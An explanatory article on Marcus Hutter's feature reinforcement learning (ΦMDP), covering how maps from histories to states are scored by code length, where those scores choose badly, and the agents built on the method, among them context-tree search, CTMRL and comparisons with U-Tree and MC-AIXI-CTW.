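# Feature Reinforcement Learning (ΦMDP): Hutter's Method for Learning States from Experience

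## The problem of finding states, and Hutter's proposal

Feature reinforcement learning, or ΦMDP, is a method for condensing a learning program's raw experience into a small set of states that the program can use to plan. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Australian National University, proposed it in 2008 and 2009. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and has to learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. The efficient methods in the field need a compact description of the current situation, called a state, which a human designer usually supplies. Hutter's method instead scores each candidate description using only the agent's own past, and searches for the one with the best score.

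Hutter first set out the method in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, which he posted on the preprint server arXiv in December 2008. A six-page version with the same title appeared in the proceedings of the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009. Hutter published the full account, *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, in December 2009 in the first issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*.

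### Histories, and why an agent cannot count them

The setup is the standard one for learning agents. Time runs in cycles, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In cycle t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₜ, which is a number, and then takes an action aₜ, such as moving a limb. Rewards may be rare: a chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The history at time t is the whole record up to the moment of choice:

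hₜ = o₁r₁a₁ o₂r₂a₂ … oₜ₋₁rₜ₋₁aₜ₋₁ oₜrₜ

The environment is a possibly random function that takes the history and the latest action and returns the next observation and reward. The agent is a function from histories to actions. Hutter assumes there are only a few actions and finitely many reward values. He assumes nothing about the observations, which may be huge in number or infinite, because he designed the method for inputs such as camera images.

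If the agent knew the environment function, the best way to act would be well defined, and the only obstacle would be computing time. An agent that does not know the function has to estimate from experience what its actions lead to, and the simplest way to do this is to count. If pressing a lever in a certain situation brought a reward seven times out of ten, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate of the probability of a reward next time. But counting requires situations that recur, and complete histories never do. The history grows by one observation each cycle, so the agent meets each history only once. The agent also cannot start over and replay the same opening, because Hutter's setting has no resets.

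The usual remedy is to assume that most of the past does not matter. A process has the Markov property if its current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with this property, plus actions and rewards. The probability T(s,a,s′) of moving to state s′ depends only on the current state s and the action a, and the reward depends only on s, a and s′. An agent in an MDP with a few dozen states returns to the same states often, so its counts soon give good estimates of the transition probabilities.

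What the agent then wants to know is how much reward an action will bring in the long run. To keep the sum of future rewards finite, researchers discount it: they multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly how far ahead the agent looks, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about a hundred steps. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the sum runs over all possible next states s′:

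Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′) · [ R(s,a,s′) + γ · max Q(s′,a′) ]

Here R(s,a,s′) is the expected reward for that transition, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. For a finite MDP with known probabilities, dynamic programming solves these equations in polynomial time, and the optimal agent takes the action with the largest Q-value.

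Many environments have a Markov state that the agent cannot see. For example, a robot in a corridor with ten identical doors may receive the same image at each of them. Such an environment is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose observations only partly reveal its state. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews known results showing that planning in an MDP is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, while planning in POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. These results assume that the agent already knows the probabilities. In 2009, Hutter called learning a POMDP from experience an "open problem".

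### Between small MDPs and AIXI

Hutter had earlier dropped the Markov assumption altogether. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an ideal agent that treats complete histories as its states. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives the simpler ones exponentially more weight, updates the weights as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture. No computer can run it, because the mixture covers all programs and no procedure can tell in general which of them will keep producing output. A computation can therefore approach the true weights from below, but it can't determine how close it is. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI in its original form, with an unlimited future, is not even limit computable, meaning that no ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's choices. *From AGI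 to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, states that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive.

Researchers could solve small MDPs, but the universal agent existed only in theory. Extensions of the MDP to continuous states or partial observation existed, but Hutter judged their algorithms "much more brittle". To turn a messy real problem into a small MDP, a designer had to look at the raw observations and decide what should count as a state. Hutter calls this "an art" and gives the example of a mobile robot with a camera in an unfamiliar place. An engineer can list image features that might be useful there, but cannot know in advance which ones will be, because that depends on the place and the task.

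### Maps from histories to states

Hutter defines the feature map Φ as a function that takes a history and returns a state, s = Φ(h). The agent treats two histories with the same state as the same situation. A map therefore partitions the set of all possible histories into non-overlapping groups, one for each state, and any such partition defines a map, up to the names of the states. A state may be a bare label, or it may have parts, such as the shape, colour and size of an object that a robot is tracking. These parts are the features that give the method its name.

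If the agent applies Φ at every step, its long record of observations, rewards and actions turns into a shorter one of states, rewards and actions. The rewards stay unchanged because they define the agent's goal. With a good map, the next state depends, at least approximately, only on the present state and action, so that the new record looks like the record of an MDP, and the states keep whatever in the history helps to predict future reward.

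Hutter argues from examples that such maps exist for a wide range of problems. In chess against an opponent who never changes strategy, the current board position is enough, so Φ(hₜ) = oₜ. Castling rights and draws by repetition also depend on earlier moves, but a program that ignored this would play almost as well. The example requires a fixed opponent because earlier games would also matter against a player who adapts.

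A single photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show whether the ball is rising or falling. Two consecutive photographs give its position and velocity, which determine its future motion in classical physics, so Φ maps the history to the last two observations, Φ(hₜ) = oₜ₋₁oₜ.

For a series of independent trials with unknown probabilities, such as a clinical trial, the map can return the number of times each outcome has occurred, because the order of the outcomes carries no further information. This example is less tidy than the other two because the total count rises with each patient, so the counts never recur. Getting a small MDP requires coarsening them, for instance by rounding the proportions. The reduction to a finite MDP is therefore only approximate, which is all Hutter claims for such problems.

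His last positive example is the POMDP. Given the history, one can calculate the probability that the environment is now in each hidden state. These probabilities form the belief vector, which contains all the information the history gives about the hidden state. Its entries vary continuously, so the map has to round them to a finite grid. Hutter concludes that ΦMDP generalises POMDPs, which is true in the sense that a suitable map exists. But calculating a belief vector requires the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. Hutter is more careful about whether his method would find such a map from experience, and calls it "conceivable" that the method reduces a POMDP to an approximation of its belief states.

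The identity map, Φ(h) = h, is sufficient in every environment because it keeps the whole history. But it is useless, because every state occurs only once. Every count is therefore one or zero, and the agent learns nothing it could carry over to the next cycle. A good map must be sufficient and also have few enough states for the agent to visit each of them often, and these two requirements conflict.

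Hutter uses rewards to decide which details to include in the state. A detail belongs there if it helps to predict reward, directly or through later states, and otherwise the map may drop it. Requiring the map to predict the next observation "well enough" would not settle which details to keep, because what counts as well enough depends on the task. Hutter points out that small differences between two images are irrelevant to someone driving a car, but may distinguish an original from a copy for someone buying a painting. No fixed measure of similarity between observations fits both cases, and a map that kept every detail of possible interest would in effect be the identity again.

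### What Hutter set out to supply

Both papers mainly aimed to define a criterion, a formula that takes a map and a history and returns a number that is small when the map leads to a good MDP. The agent must be able to compute this number from its past experience and at most some generic background knowledge. Hutter assumed that the agent does not know its environment and observes only part of it, that gathering experience can take a lot of resources, and that some mistakes may be irreversible. The agent also has no simulator to generate extra data, because a simulator would be a model of the environment, which the agent has yet to learn. Hutter wrote that no criterion existed for this general setup. His criterion measures how few bits are needed to write down the states and rewards that a map produces.

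Such a number turns the vague task of finding a good representation into an optimisation problem, to which a programmer can apply any search method. The criterion also requires less work than the Bayesian approaches of the time, which maintain a full probability model of the observations. Under ΦMDP, an agent with a camera only has to predict states and rewards, whereas those approaches would require it to learn to predict images.

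Hutter also wanted the scheme to be complete, so he gave at least one simple, concrete algorithm for each component, from the random search over maps to the choice of actions, and assembled them into a single agent. He presented these components as a base for others to build on. He acknowledged that plain MDPs, whose states have no internal structure, are "clearly limited to very simple tasks", and planned to extend the method to structured states in a companion paper.

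Both versions of the paper close with the same two open problems. The first is how to search the enormous number of possible maps, since Hutter had no clever way of proposing promising ones. The second is whether his criterion is the right one. By the end of each paper he had derived a second, improved score, but he left open whether minimising it was the right thing to do. This is a large gap because the criterion is the work's main contribution, and much of the later research on ΦMDP has aimed to settle the question or replace the score.

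### U-Tree, the main forerunner

Andrew McCallum, at the University of Rochester, had already built an algorithm that learned states from histories in the mid-1990s, called U-Tree. It sorts histories with a tree in which each branching point tests one feature of the record at one point in time, such as the action one step ago or a sensor reading two steps ago. Each leaf is a state with its own Q-values. McCallum explains in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* that the tree starts as a single leaf, so all histories count as the same state. The algorithm then tries out provisional branches below each leaf and compares the future discounted rewards that followed the histories in each branch. If a statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, indicates that these rewards come from different distributions, the provisional branches become permanent and the state splits. An older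 version, Utile Suffix Memory, worked in much the same way, but Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) note in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* that it could not pick out individual components of an observation.

McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated driving task. The agent steered a car through slower and faster trucks on a four-lane highway, and could look in only one direction at a time. It lost 10 points for scraping past a slow truck and 1 point for each step that a fast truck honked from behind, and gained 0.1 for clear progress. The simulation had over 21,000 world states and more than 2,500 distinct sensor readings, and in some situations the agent needed to remember three steps. A fixed window of three readings would have produced more than 15 billion states (2,500³). U-Tree found a solution with 143 states that drove better than a policy an expert had written by hand in two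 hours. Hutter's premise that a small set of states can be enough for a task with a vast number of histories therefore had experimental support more than a decade before his paper.

ΦMDP differs from U-Tree in two ways. First, Hutter's maps can be any functions of the history, of which trees are a simple special case. Second, U-Tree decides whether to split a leaf by a local test on the rewards that followed the histories in that leaf, whereas ΦMDP uses a global cost. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) explains that the agent accepts or rejects a map based on an evaluation of the whole map. When a state splits in two, every state that used to lead to it has two successors in its place, so the agent has more transition probabilities to learn. A local test on future rewards ignores these extra probabilities, but a score for the whole map can weigh them against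 the gain in predicting reward. Experiments are needed to tell whether the global score finds better maps in practice. Hutter thought the comparison "might be interesting" but did not run it in 2009.

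## How a map is scored, and when the score misleads

The agent needs only the length of the compressed file, so it can compute how many bits a map's states and rewards would take up without writing the file. Regular sequences compress well, so a short file is a sign that the states and rewards contain some regularity.

### Code length

Take a sequence of n symbols from an alphabet of m symbols, in which symbol i occurs nᵢ times. Hutter puts its code length (CL) at

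CL = n·H + ((m−1)/2) · log n

with logarithms to base 2. H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, H = −Σ (nᵢ/n) log(nᵢ/n). It is the average number of bits per symbol that the best code needs when the frequencies are known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a symbol that never varies has an entropy of 0. For a coin that lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses, H is 0.469, so the first term comes to 469 bits.

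The second term is the number of bits needed to write down the frequencies, which a reader needs to decode the file. A sample of size n determines a frequency only to within about 1/√n, so further digits would be wasted. Writing a frequency to that precision takes ½ log n bits. Only m−1 frequencies have to be written down because the last one follows from the rest. For the biased coin, that means one frequency, which adds 5 bits and brings the total to 474.

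Hutter gets the same code length, up to a constant, in three other ways: encoding the exact symbol counts and then the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with those counts, predicting each symbol from the counts so far, and averaging over all possible symbol frequencies with a Bayesian prior. The score therefore does not depend on one particular compression scheme, but it omits the constants, which can matter when the history is short.

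### From code length to the cost of a map

If the states really form an MDP, the states that follow a given state-action pair are independent draws from one distribution. The agent can therefore collect the successors of each pair (s,a) in a separate list, apply the formula to each list, and add up the results. For the rewards it keeps one list for each triple (s,a,s′). The actions need no code because the agent chose them itself. The score of a map is then

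Cost(Φ|h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ)

The last term is the number of bits needed to describe the map. It favours the simplest of the maps that agree on everything seen so far but would differ on longer histories. Hutter allows the agent to drop this term when searching only a small class of simple maps, and it is zero in the examples below.

Neither of the first two terms works alone. If the agent scored only the states, the map that sends every history to a single state would need zero bits and get the best score in every environment. If it scored only the rewards, nothing would limit the number of states. Under the identity map, every reward list has one entry, to which the formula assigns zero bits, so a useless map would get a perfect score. When the two terms are added, the state term penalizes detail, while the reward term penalizes a map for leaving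 out detail that helps predict rewards.

The identity map is still a problem for the sum. Its successor lists also have one entry each, so the formula, taken literally, gives its states a code length of zero too. Hutter notes that the frequency-based coding "breaks down" when no state repeats, so the score is meaningful only for maps whose states recur.

Cost resembles the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics, which recommends the model that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with its help, but Hutter denies that it is an ordinary case of MDL. In MDL, every candidate model must encode the same data. In ΦMDP, the observations are not coded and the states depend on the map being tested, so two maps are scored on different data. A reader could also decode the states and rewards without knowing the map, which makes CL(Φ) redundant as part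 of the code. Hutter prefers to view Cost as the length of an indirect code for the rewards alone. MDL motivates the criterion, but its usual justification does not carry over, so the criterion has to be tested on actual cases.

### A case where Cost chooses well

Hutter's own test case has observations that are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and a reward that depends on the last two of them: rₜ = 2oₜ₋₁ + oₜ. The reward is thus 0, 1, 2 or 3. The candidate maps keep the last k observations, and k = 2 is plainly the right choice. To keep the example small, Hutter lets the reward depend only on the state just reached. After 1,000 steps his formulas give these lengths in bits:

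| k | Number of states | States | Rewards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

With k = 0, the agent has to treat the rewards as random draws from four values, so encoding each reward takes 2 bits. With k = 2, the state determines the reward, so the reward code consists only of its parameters. Encoding the states takes 1 bit per step because each state has two equally likely successors. Keeping a third observation doesn't improve the predictions and adds 183 bits of parameters.

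The right map also needs enough data before it gets the lowest score. At n = 16 the empty map scores 38 bits and the k = 2 map scores 40, because over 16 steps the k = 2 map does not save enough bits to offset its twelve parameter terms of log(n/4) bits. By n = 25 the k = 2 map is ahead, with 56.7 bits against 57.0 for the empty map. This delay is desirable, because an agent should not read patterns into a handful of observations.

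In the row for k = 1, the map scores worse than the empty one, even though remembering one observation halves the uncertainty about the reward, from 2 bits to 1. The map saves one bit on each reward but needs another to code the state, which is itself a coin flip. Hutter remarks that the approximate model is "just not good enough" here and expects approximate models to do better in realistic examples. The poor score does no harm in this environment because the agent has only one action, but the same exchange of one bit for another does harm when the agent has a choice to make.

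### A case where Cost chooses badly

Suppose the observation is again a fair coin flip, but the agent now has two actions, 0 and 1. The next reward is 1 if the action matches the current observation and 0 otherwise. The agent has gathered its history by acting at random. It should learn the trivial policy of copying the observation. The figures that follow are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from experiments.

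The blind map sends every history to one state, so coding the states takes no bits. The rewards form two lists, one for each action, and each list looks like fair coin flips. The total is therefore n + log(n/2), or about 1,009 bits at n = 1,000.

The other candidate keeps the latest observation as the state. It has four state-action pairs, each followed by an unpredictable next state, so encoding the states takes n + 2 log(n/4), or about 1,016 bits. The rewards are fully determined, but the parameters of the eight lists still take 4 log(n/8), or about 28 bits. The total is about 1,044 bits.

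The blind map scores better by 35 bits. An agent that adopts it cannot tell the two situations apart and earns a reward on half the steps, while with the other map it could earn one on every step. More experience makes the error worse, because the gap between the two scores after n steps is 5 log n − 15 bits, which is positive for every history longer than eight steps and reaches 85 bits after a million.

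This happens because each observation saves one bit in predicting the reward but adds a new random bit that the state code has to record. If the observations were easier to predict, the right map would have the lower Cost. With a coin that repeats its previous value nine times in ten, the observation map has a Cost of about 510 bits, while the blind map's is still 1,009. Cost therefore undervalues information that is useful but unpredictable, and much of what an agent needs to observe is of this kind, such as a card it has just drawn or an obstacle that has just appeared.

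### ICost

Hutter saw part of the problem in 2009. Since only the rewards matter in the end, he wrote, a score that also codes the "spurious" states probably penalises large state spaces too heavily. His second score removes the states by summing over every sequence of states that could have occurred:

P(rewards | actions) = Σ P(states | actions) · P(rewards | states, actions)

ICost(Φ|h) = −log P(rewards | actions) + ½ M log n + CL(Φ)

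The agent estimates the probabilities on the right of the first line by counting, as before. M is the number of parameters, which Hutter sets at m(m−1)·|A|·(|R|−1) for m states, |A| actions and |R| possible rewards. The sum has very many terms, but the agent can compute it as a product of matrices in time proportional to m²n. The observations now affect the score only through the estimated probabilities.

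ICost also fails on the matching problem. Under the observation map, each state is equally likely at every step, so summing over the states gives each reward a probability of one half whatever the action, and the rewards take n bits to code. They also take n bits under the blind map. The choice therefore depends on the parameter count M, which is 0 for the blind map and 4 for the observation map. The scores are about 1,000 and 1,020, so ICost selects the blind map. Hutter's count favors the blind map by omitting the one reward probability it must estimate per action, but a full count of 2 parameters against 12 leads to the same choice.

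ICost measures how well someone who knows the actions but never sees the observations could predict the rewards. The agent has the advantage of seeing the observation before it acts, but the sum over states averages this advantage out.

Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, described both weaknesses in general terms. They treated the observations as side information for predicting the rewards, and warned that minimising ICost need not make use of side information that leaves the entropy rate, the long-run average number of bits per symbol, unchanged. A hint that helps for only a few steps ahead does not affect this rate, and in the matching problem the observation helps predict exactly one reward. Their warning about the original Cost concerns maps that are not injective, meaning that the observations cannot be reconstructed from the sequence of states.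 Allowing such maps, they wrote, risks "a smaller than desired state space", and the blind map is the extreme case.

Hutter and Sunehag had a safer option, coding observations and rewards together. All candidate maps then have to encode the same data, as in ordinary MDL. On the matching problem, the blind map would need about 2 bits per step and the observation map about 1, so the right map would clearly score better. As they noted, this approach can produce an unnecessarily complicated set of states, because the agent now has to model observations that have no bearing on reward.

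### Putting weights on the terms

The first repair that researchers used in a working agent was simpler. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, put a weight α between 0 and 1 on the states and 1−α on the rewards:

weighted cost = α · CL(states | actions) + (1−α) · CL(rewards | states, actions)

They also multiplied the parameter term in each code length by a factor β. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the score is half the original Cost without the term for the map, so it ranks maps in the same order. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the observation map, which is the right one, now wins the matching problem by a wide margin. The blind map scores 0.9 × 1,009, or about 908 bits, and the observation map scores 0.1 × 1,016 + 0.9 × 28, or about 127.

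Nguyen and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 0.1 in their experiments. They chose a small α to emphasize reward prediction and to widen the gap between good and bad maps, which speeds up a random search. They chose a small β because the parameter terms of a good map can be so large that a limited history never offsets them. They noted that such weights are common in statistics, where the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, amounts to β = 2/log n.

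They also claimed that both weights become unnecessary when the history is very long. This is plausible for β, since the parameter terms grow only logarithmically. But α changes what the agent is looking for, so more data can't replace it. The matching problem is a counterexample. At α = 0.5, the blind map scores best at every length beyond eight steps.

No fixed value of α is safe either. Suppose a match is rewarded with probability 0.6 and a mismatch with probability 0.4. Copying the observation is still the best policy, but knowing the observation now saves only 0.03 bits per reward, while recording the next observation still takes a full bit. At α = 0.1 the blind map scores 908 and the observation map 1,001, so the agent would choose the blind map and discard the only useful thing it sees. For this environment α would have to be below about 0.03, and an agent cannot know that in advance.

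In the Australian National University thesis *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, Nguyen tested the cost functions on various toy examples and also found problems with the original functions.

### The objection from injective maps

In 2013 the same group raised a different objection, about maps with too many states. The working agents of the time used suffix trees, which assign a history to a state by reading its most recent symbols. Any such tree with at least one branching reads the latest observation at each step, so the sequence of states reveals the whole sequence of observations. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) concluded in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* that for these maps Cost is simply a penalised likelihood of the observations, which measures how well the model predicts everything the agent sees, minus a penalty for complexity.

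This undercuts one of the main reasons for the method, which was to spare the agent from predicting its observations. With a non-empty suffix tree, the score again depends on how well they are predicted. Suppose that each observation in the matching problem carried a second bit, irrelevant to reward, which usually repeated its value from two steps earlier. A tree that remembered two observations could predict this bit. That would shorten the code by an amount proportional to the length of the history, while the extra parameters would lengthen it only logarithmically. Once the history was long enough, the larger tree would have the lower Cost, even though its extra states were irrelevant to reward. In their 2014 review, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter wrote that the score can be "led astray" in this way and produce maps much larger than necessary.

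Hutter and Sunehag had already observed in 2010 that for injective maps the original Cost equals the joint code for observations and rewards. This was good news for them, because their strongest guarantee covers the joint code. Coding all the observations does protect the agent from choosing a blind map, but it also exposes the agent to the irrelevant detail that ΦMDP was supposed to filter out. A small α gives the state code less weight but does not change what it contains.

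### Scoring the values directly

Hutter had considered going further in 2009. An agent chooses actions by discounted sums of reward, so a score could ignore the individual rewards and measure only how well a map predicts the sums. He rejected the idea as infeasible because his learning and planning algorithms needed a model of the individual rewards. Daswani and colleagues removed the obstacle by using an algorithm that needs no such model. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and corrects it after every step by a fraction of the error

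Δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ · max Q(sₜ₊₁,a) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)

which is the difference between what the agent's latest step suggests the action is worth and what the table had predicted. Their value-based cost is half the sum of the squared errors under the best table for the map, plus a charge for the size of the table:

value-based cost = min ½ Σ Δₜ² + (β/2) · |S| · |A| · log n

Here |S| is the number of states. The formula can still be read as a code length. The first term is the length of the code for the rewards, using a bell curve centred on the value that the table implies, and the second is the length of the code for the table's entries. The formula also extends to agents that replace the table with a weighted sum of features, where the second term depends on the number of features.

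On the matching problem, the blind map gives a predicted reward of one half at every step, which is always wrong by one half. Over 1,000 steps the squared errors total 250. Half of that is 125, and the map's two table entries add 10 at β = 1, for a score of 135. The observation map has no errors, so its score is 20, all from its four table entries. The next coin flip is as unpredictable as before, but it no longer adds to the score, because both states have the same value for an agent that copies what it sees. An unpredictable observation adds to this score only when it changes the reward the agent can expect.

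The table below gives the scores for the original problem and two noisier versions, with n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and β = 1. Each cell lists the blind map's score first and the observation map's score second, and a lower score is better.

| Chance of reward (match / mismatch) | Cost | ICost | Weighted cost | Value-based cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1,009 / 1,044 | 1,000 / 1,020 | 908 / 127 | 135 / 20 |
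| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,009 / 1,513 | 1,000 / 1,020 | 908 / 549 | 135 / 65 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 1,009 / 2,015 | 1,000 / 1,020 | 908 / 1,001 | 135 / 140 |

In the noisiest version, the value-based cost also favours the blind map, but only for the first 2,200 steps or so. The blind map's errors grow slightly faster than the observation map's, so the observation map scores better once there is more data. Under the other three scores, the observation map never overtakes the blind map.

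The value-based cost has its own tuning problem, because squared errors depend on the units of reward and the penalty for the table does not. If a match gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 1 in the original problem, the blind map would score 11 and the observation map 20, and the agent would need about 11,000 steps to find the right map. Code lengths do not change when someone rescales the rewards. The factor β has to compensate for the reward scale, and Daswani and colleagues set it separately for each task, at values from 0.02 to 2. They suspected that the best value depends on how random the environment is.

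Giving up the model also has disadvantages. An agent that has learned transition probabilities can plan with them and often needs less data, as Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter note in their 2014 review. They also mention a score, unexamined at the time, that would keep the model but judge it by the values it yields. The value-based cost also requires the agent to run Q-learning over its stored history for each candidate map, sometimes several times. In *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, Daswani writes that this cost allows smaller sets of states, but lists the random search over maps and the storage of the uncompressed history among the method's major unsolved problems.

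## Agents built on the idea and how they performed

Besides a score for maps, a working agent needs a way to propose maps and a way to choose actions. Hutter gave simple versions of both in 2009 and combined them in one loop.

### The 2009 agent

The maps in Hutter's loop are context trees, which read further back in some cases than in others. A tree for the observations 0 and 1 might have the states 0, 01, 011 and 111. If the latest observation is 0, the agent reads no further. If it is 1, the agent also reads the one before, and so on. The agent starts with a single state for all histories and then repeats five steps:

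1. It picks a state at random and tosses a coin. On heads, it splits the state by reading one observation further back, so that 01 becomes 001 and 101. On tails, it merges the state with those that differ from it only in the oldest observation, provided they are all states of the tree.
2. It computes the Cost of the new tree on the history so far. It always accepts a cheaper tree, and it accepts one that costs d bits more with probability 2⁻ᵈ.
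3. It takes the cheapest tree found so far and estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards of its MDP by counting.
4. It adds an imaginary state with a very high reward, which makes rarely tried actions look attractive.
5. It solves the Bellman equation for the enlarged MDP, takes the action with the largest Q-value, and records what follows.

The acceptance rule comes from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends. The rule accepts a tree one bit worse half the time, and a tree ten bits worse about once in a thousand tries. Annealing normally lowers this tolerance on a schedule. Hutter's rule has no schedule, but differences in Cost tend to grow as the history gets longer, which has a similar effect.

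The imaginary state encourages the agent to keep trying actions it might otherwise abandon too early. Hutter's example is a doctor whose first patient recovers under treatment A and whose second dies under treatment B. A greedy agent, which trusts its estimates, would prescribe A forever, even though the second patient may have died by chance. Hutter's agent counts every action in every state as having led to the imaginary state once. It therefore estimates a 1 in 10 chance of reaching that state for an action tried 9 times and a 1 in 100 chance for one tried 99 times, so it favors the actions it has tried least. Hutter notes that this kind of agent provably makes only a polynomial number of poor choices, but that guarantee comes from work on MDPs with fixed states, and this agent keeps changing its states.

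### The first experiments

The main competing agent was MC-AIXI-CTW, from *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all context trees up to a set depth, in which simpler trees start with more weight. Before each action, it simulates many random futures from this mixture and picks the action that does best in them.

Nguyen and colleagues called their 2011 experiments the first empirical evaluation of ΦMDP, though Hutter and Sunehag had credited Mahmud (2010) with first results in their 2010 paper. The 2011 agent takes 5,000 random actions, then uses the weighted cost to search once for a good tree. The number of possible trees is very large because the agent reads past actions as well as observations. With only two actions and two observations, Nguyen and colleagues' formula gives 677 trees that look back two steps and about 210 billion that look back three.

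The search considers only Markov trees, in which the current state, the next action and the next observation together determine the next state. The tree with states 0, 001, 101 and 11 is not Markov. If the agent is in state 0 and observes 1, the new state is either 001 or 101, depending on the observation before the 0, which state 0 does not include. Splitting one state of a Markov tree can therefore force the search to split several others.

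Nguyen and colleagues used parallel tempering, running ten annealing searches side by side. Searches that more readily accept worse trees explore widely, while stricter ones refine their current trees, and neighbouring searches sometimes swap trees. When a split lowers the cost, the program protects it from being merged again and copies it to the other searches. The agent then computes Q-values for the chosen tree and improves them by Q-learning as it acts. To encourage exploration, it includes one imaginary maximum reward in each average instead of using Hutter's imaginary state.

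The agent faced four small tasks with the same settings throughout:

- In the 4×4 grid, the agent earns 1 for reaching a corner and then lands in a random cell. Every cell looks the same, so it can go only by its own past moves.
- In Tiger, one of two doors hides gold (+10) and the other a tiger (−100). Listening costs 1 and indicates the right door 85% of the time.
- In the cheese maze, a mouse sees only the walls around its cell, and several of the eleven cells look alike.
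- In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the agent plays second against an opponent with a fixed optimal strategy.

The comparison also included U-Tree and Active-LZ, an agent that builds its model with the Lempel–Ziv compression scheme. Nguyen and colleagues switched off learning at intervals and measured the average reward over 5,000 actions. They averaged the results over 10 runs and left out error bars because they considered the overall conclusions clear.

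| Task | States found by ΦMDP | ΦMDP and MC-AIXI-CTW | U-Tree | Active-LZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps | Also optimal | Not optimal after 50,000 steps |
| Tiger | 39 | Equal from 10,000 steps | Slower, but positive after 50,000 steps | Far worse |
| Cheese maze | 43 | ΦMDP slightly behind at 5,000 steps, equal from 10,000 | Worse | Worse |
| Kuhn poker | 89 | Comparable | Lost money | Lost money |

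The tree that the search learned for the maze first separates the six possible wall patterns. For two of the patterns that several cells share, it also uses the last action and, where needed, the wall pattern before that, so the mouse can tell which of those cells it is in.

Nguyen and colleagues probably misdescribe the policy that ΦMDP, MC-AIXI-CTW and U-Tree learned on Tiger. They write that all three found the optimal policy, which they describe as listening twice, opening a door if the hints agree, and otherwise listening once more and going with the majority. But after a two-to-one majority the agent is only 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening a door then loses 6.5 on average. The policy as described would earn about 0.33 per step, while an agent that keeps listening until one door leads by two hints would earn about 1.08. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* reports 1.12 for its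 agent on this task, so that agent probably did keep listening.

ΦMDP finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. Once ΦMDP has its tree, each step takes one quick table update, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW has to update its model and simulate futures at every step. In MC-AIXI-CTW's original tests, near-optimal play on Tiger took 25,000 simulations and 10.6 seconds per action.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lead over U-Tree mainly to the global cost. Hutter had left this comparison open in 2009, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cost, since the two agents also differed in how they searched and explored. A cleaner test would change only the criterion. U-Tree is also more of a framework than a fixed algorithm. The MC-AIXI-CTW team found no public implementation of U-Tree when they tested it, and had to choose the splitting rules and other settings themselves.

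All four tasks suit the method because each requires only a short memory, has at most six different observations, and can be explored almost completely with 5,000 random actions. Each later extension relaxed one of these conditions.

### Computing the best tree

Random search is not guaranteed to find the tree with the shortest code length, or even a good one, in the time available. In *Context Tree Maximizing*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) replaced it with an exact calculation. Their algorithm, CTMRL, starts from the deepest nodes of a full tree and works upwards. At each node it compares the code length with and without the branches below it, and keeps the shorter option. Context tree weighting, the technique behind MC-AIXI-CTW, is closely related but averages the two options at each node. Nguyen states in his thesis that the calculation takes linear time.

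CTMRL found policies as good as those of MC-AIXI-CTW on six tasks, in about a tenth of the time. One of the six was Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The maze has 17×17 squares and four ghosts, and the game has about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. At each step the agent receives 16 bits, which indicate nearby walls, visible ghosts, food in sight or within smelling distance, and whether a power pill is active.

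CTMRL was fast, but Daswani and colleagues reported in 2013 that it needed 100 million steps of experience on Pocman. Its trees used so much memory that it discarded them at the start of each learning round and built new ones from only the previous round's history.

### Longer memory

The T-maze is a standard test of long-term memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether to turn left or right at the far end. The corridor looks the same all the way along, so the agent has to remember the sign until it reaches the junction.

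An ordinary context tree can use the sign only if its context reaches back through the whole corridor. For a corridor of 50 cells, the search would have to make about 50 splits in a row along one branch. Only the last split helps predict the reward, while the earlier ones add parameters and so raise the value of the cost function. If the agent takes a detour, the sign is even further back in its history.

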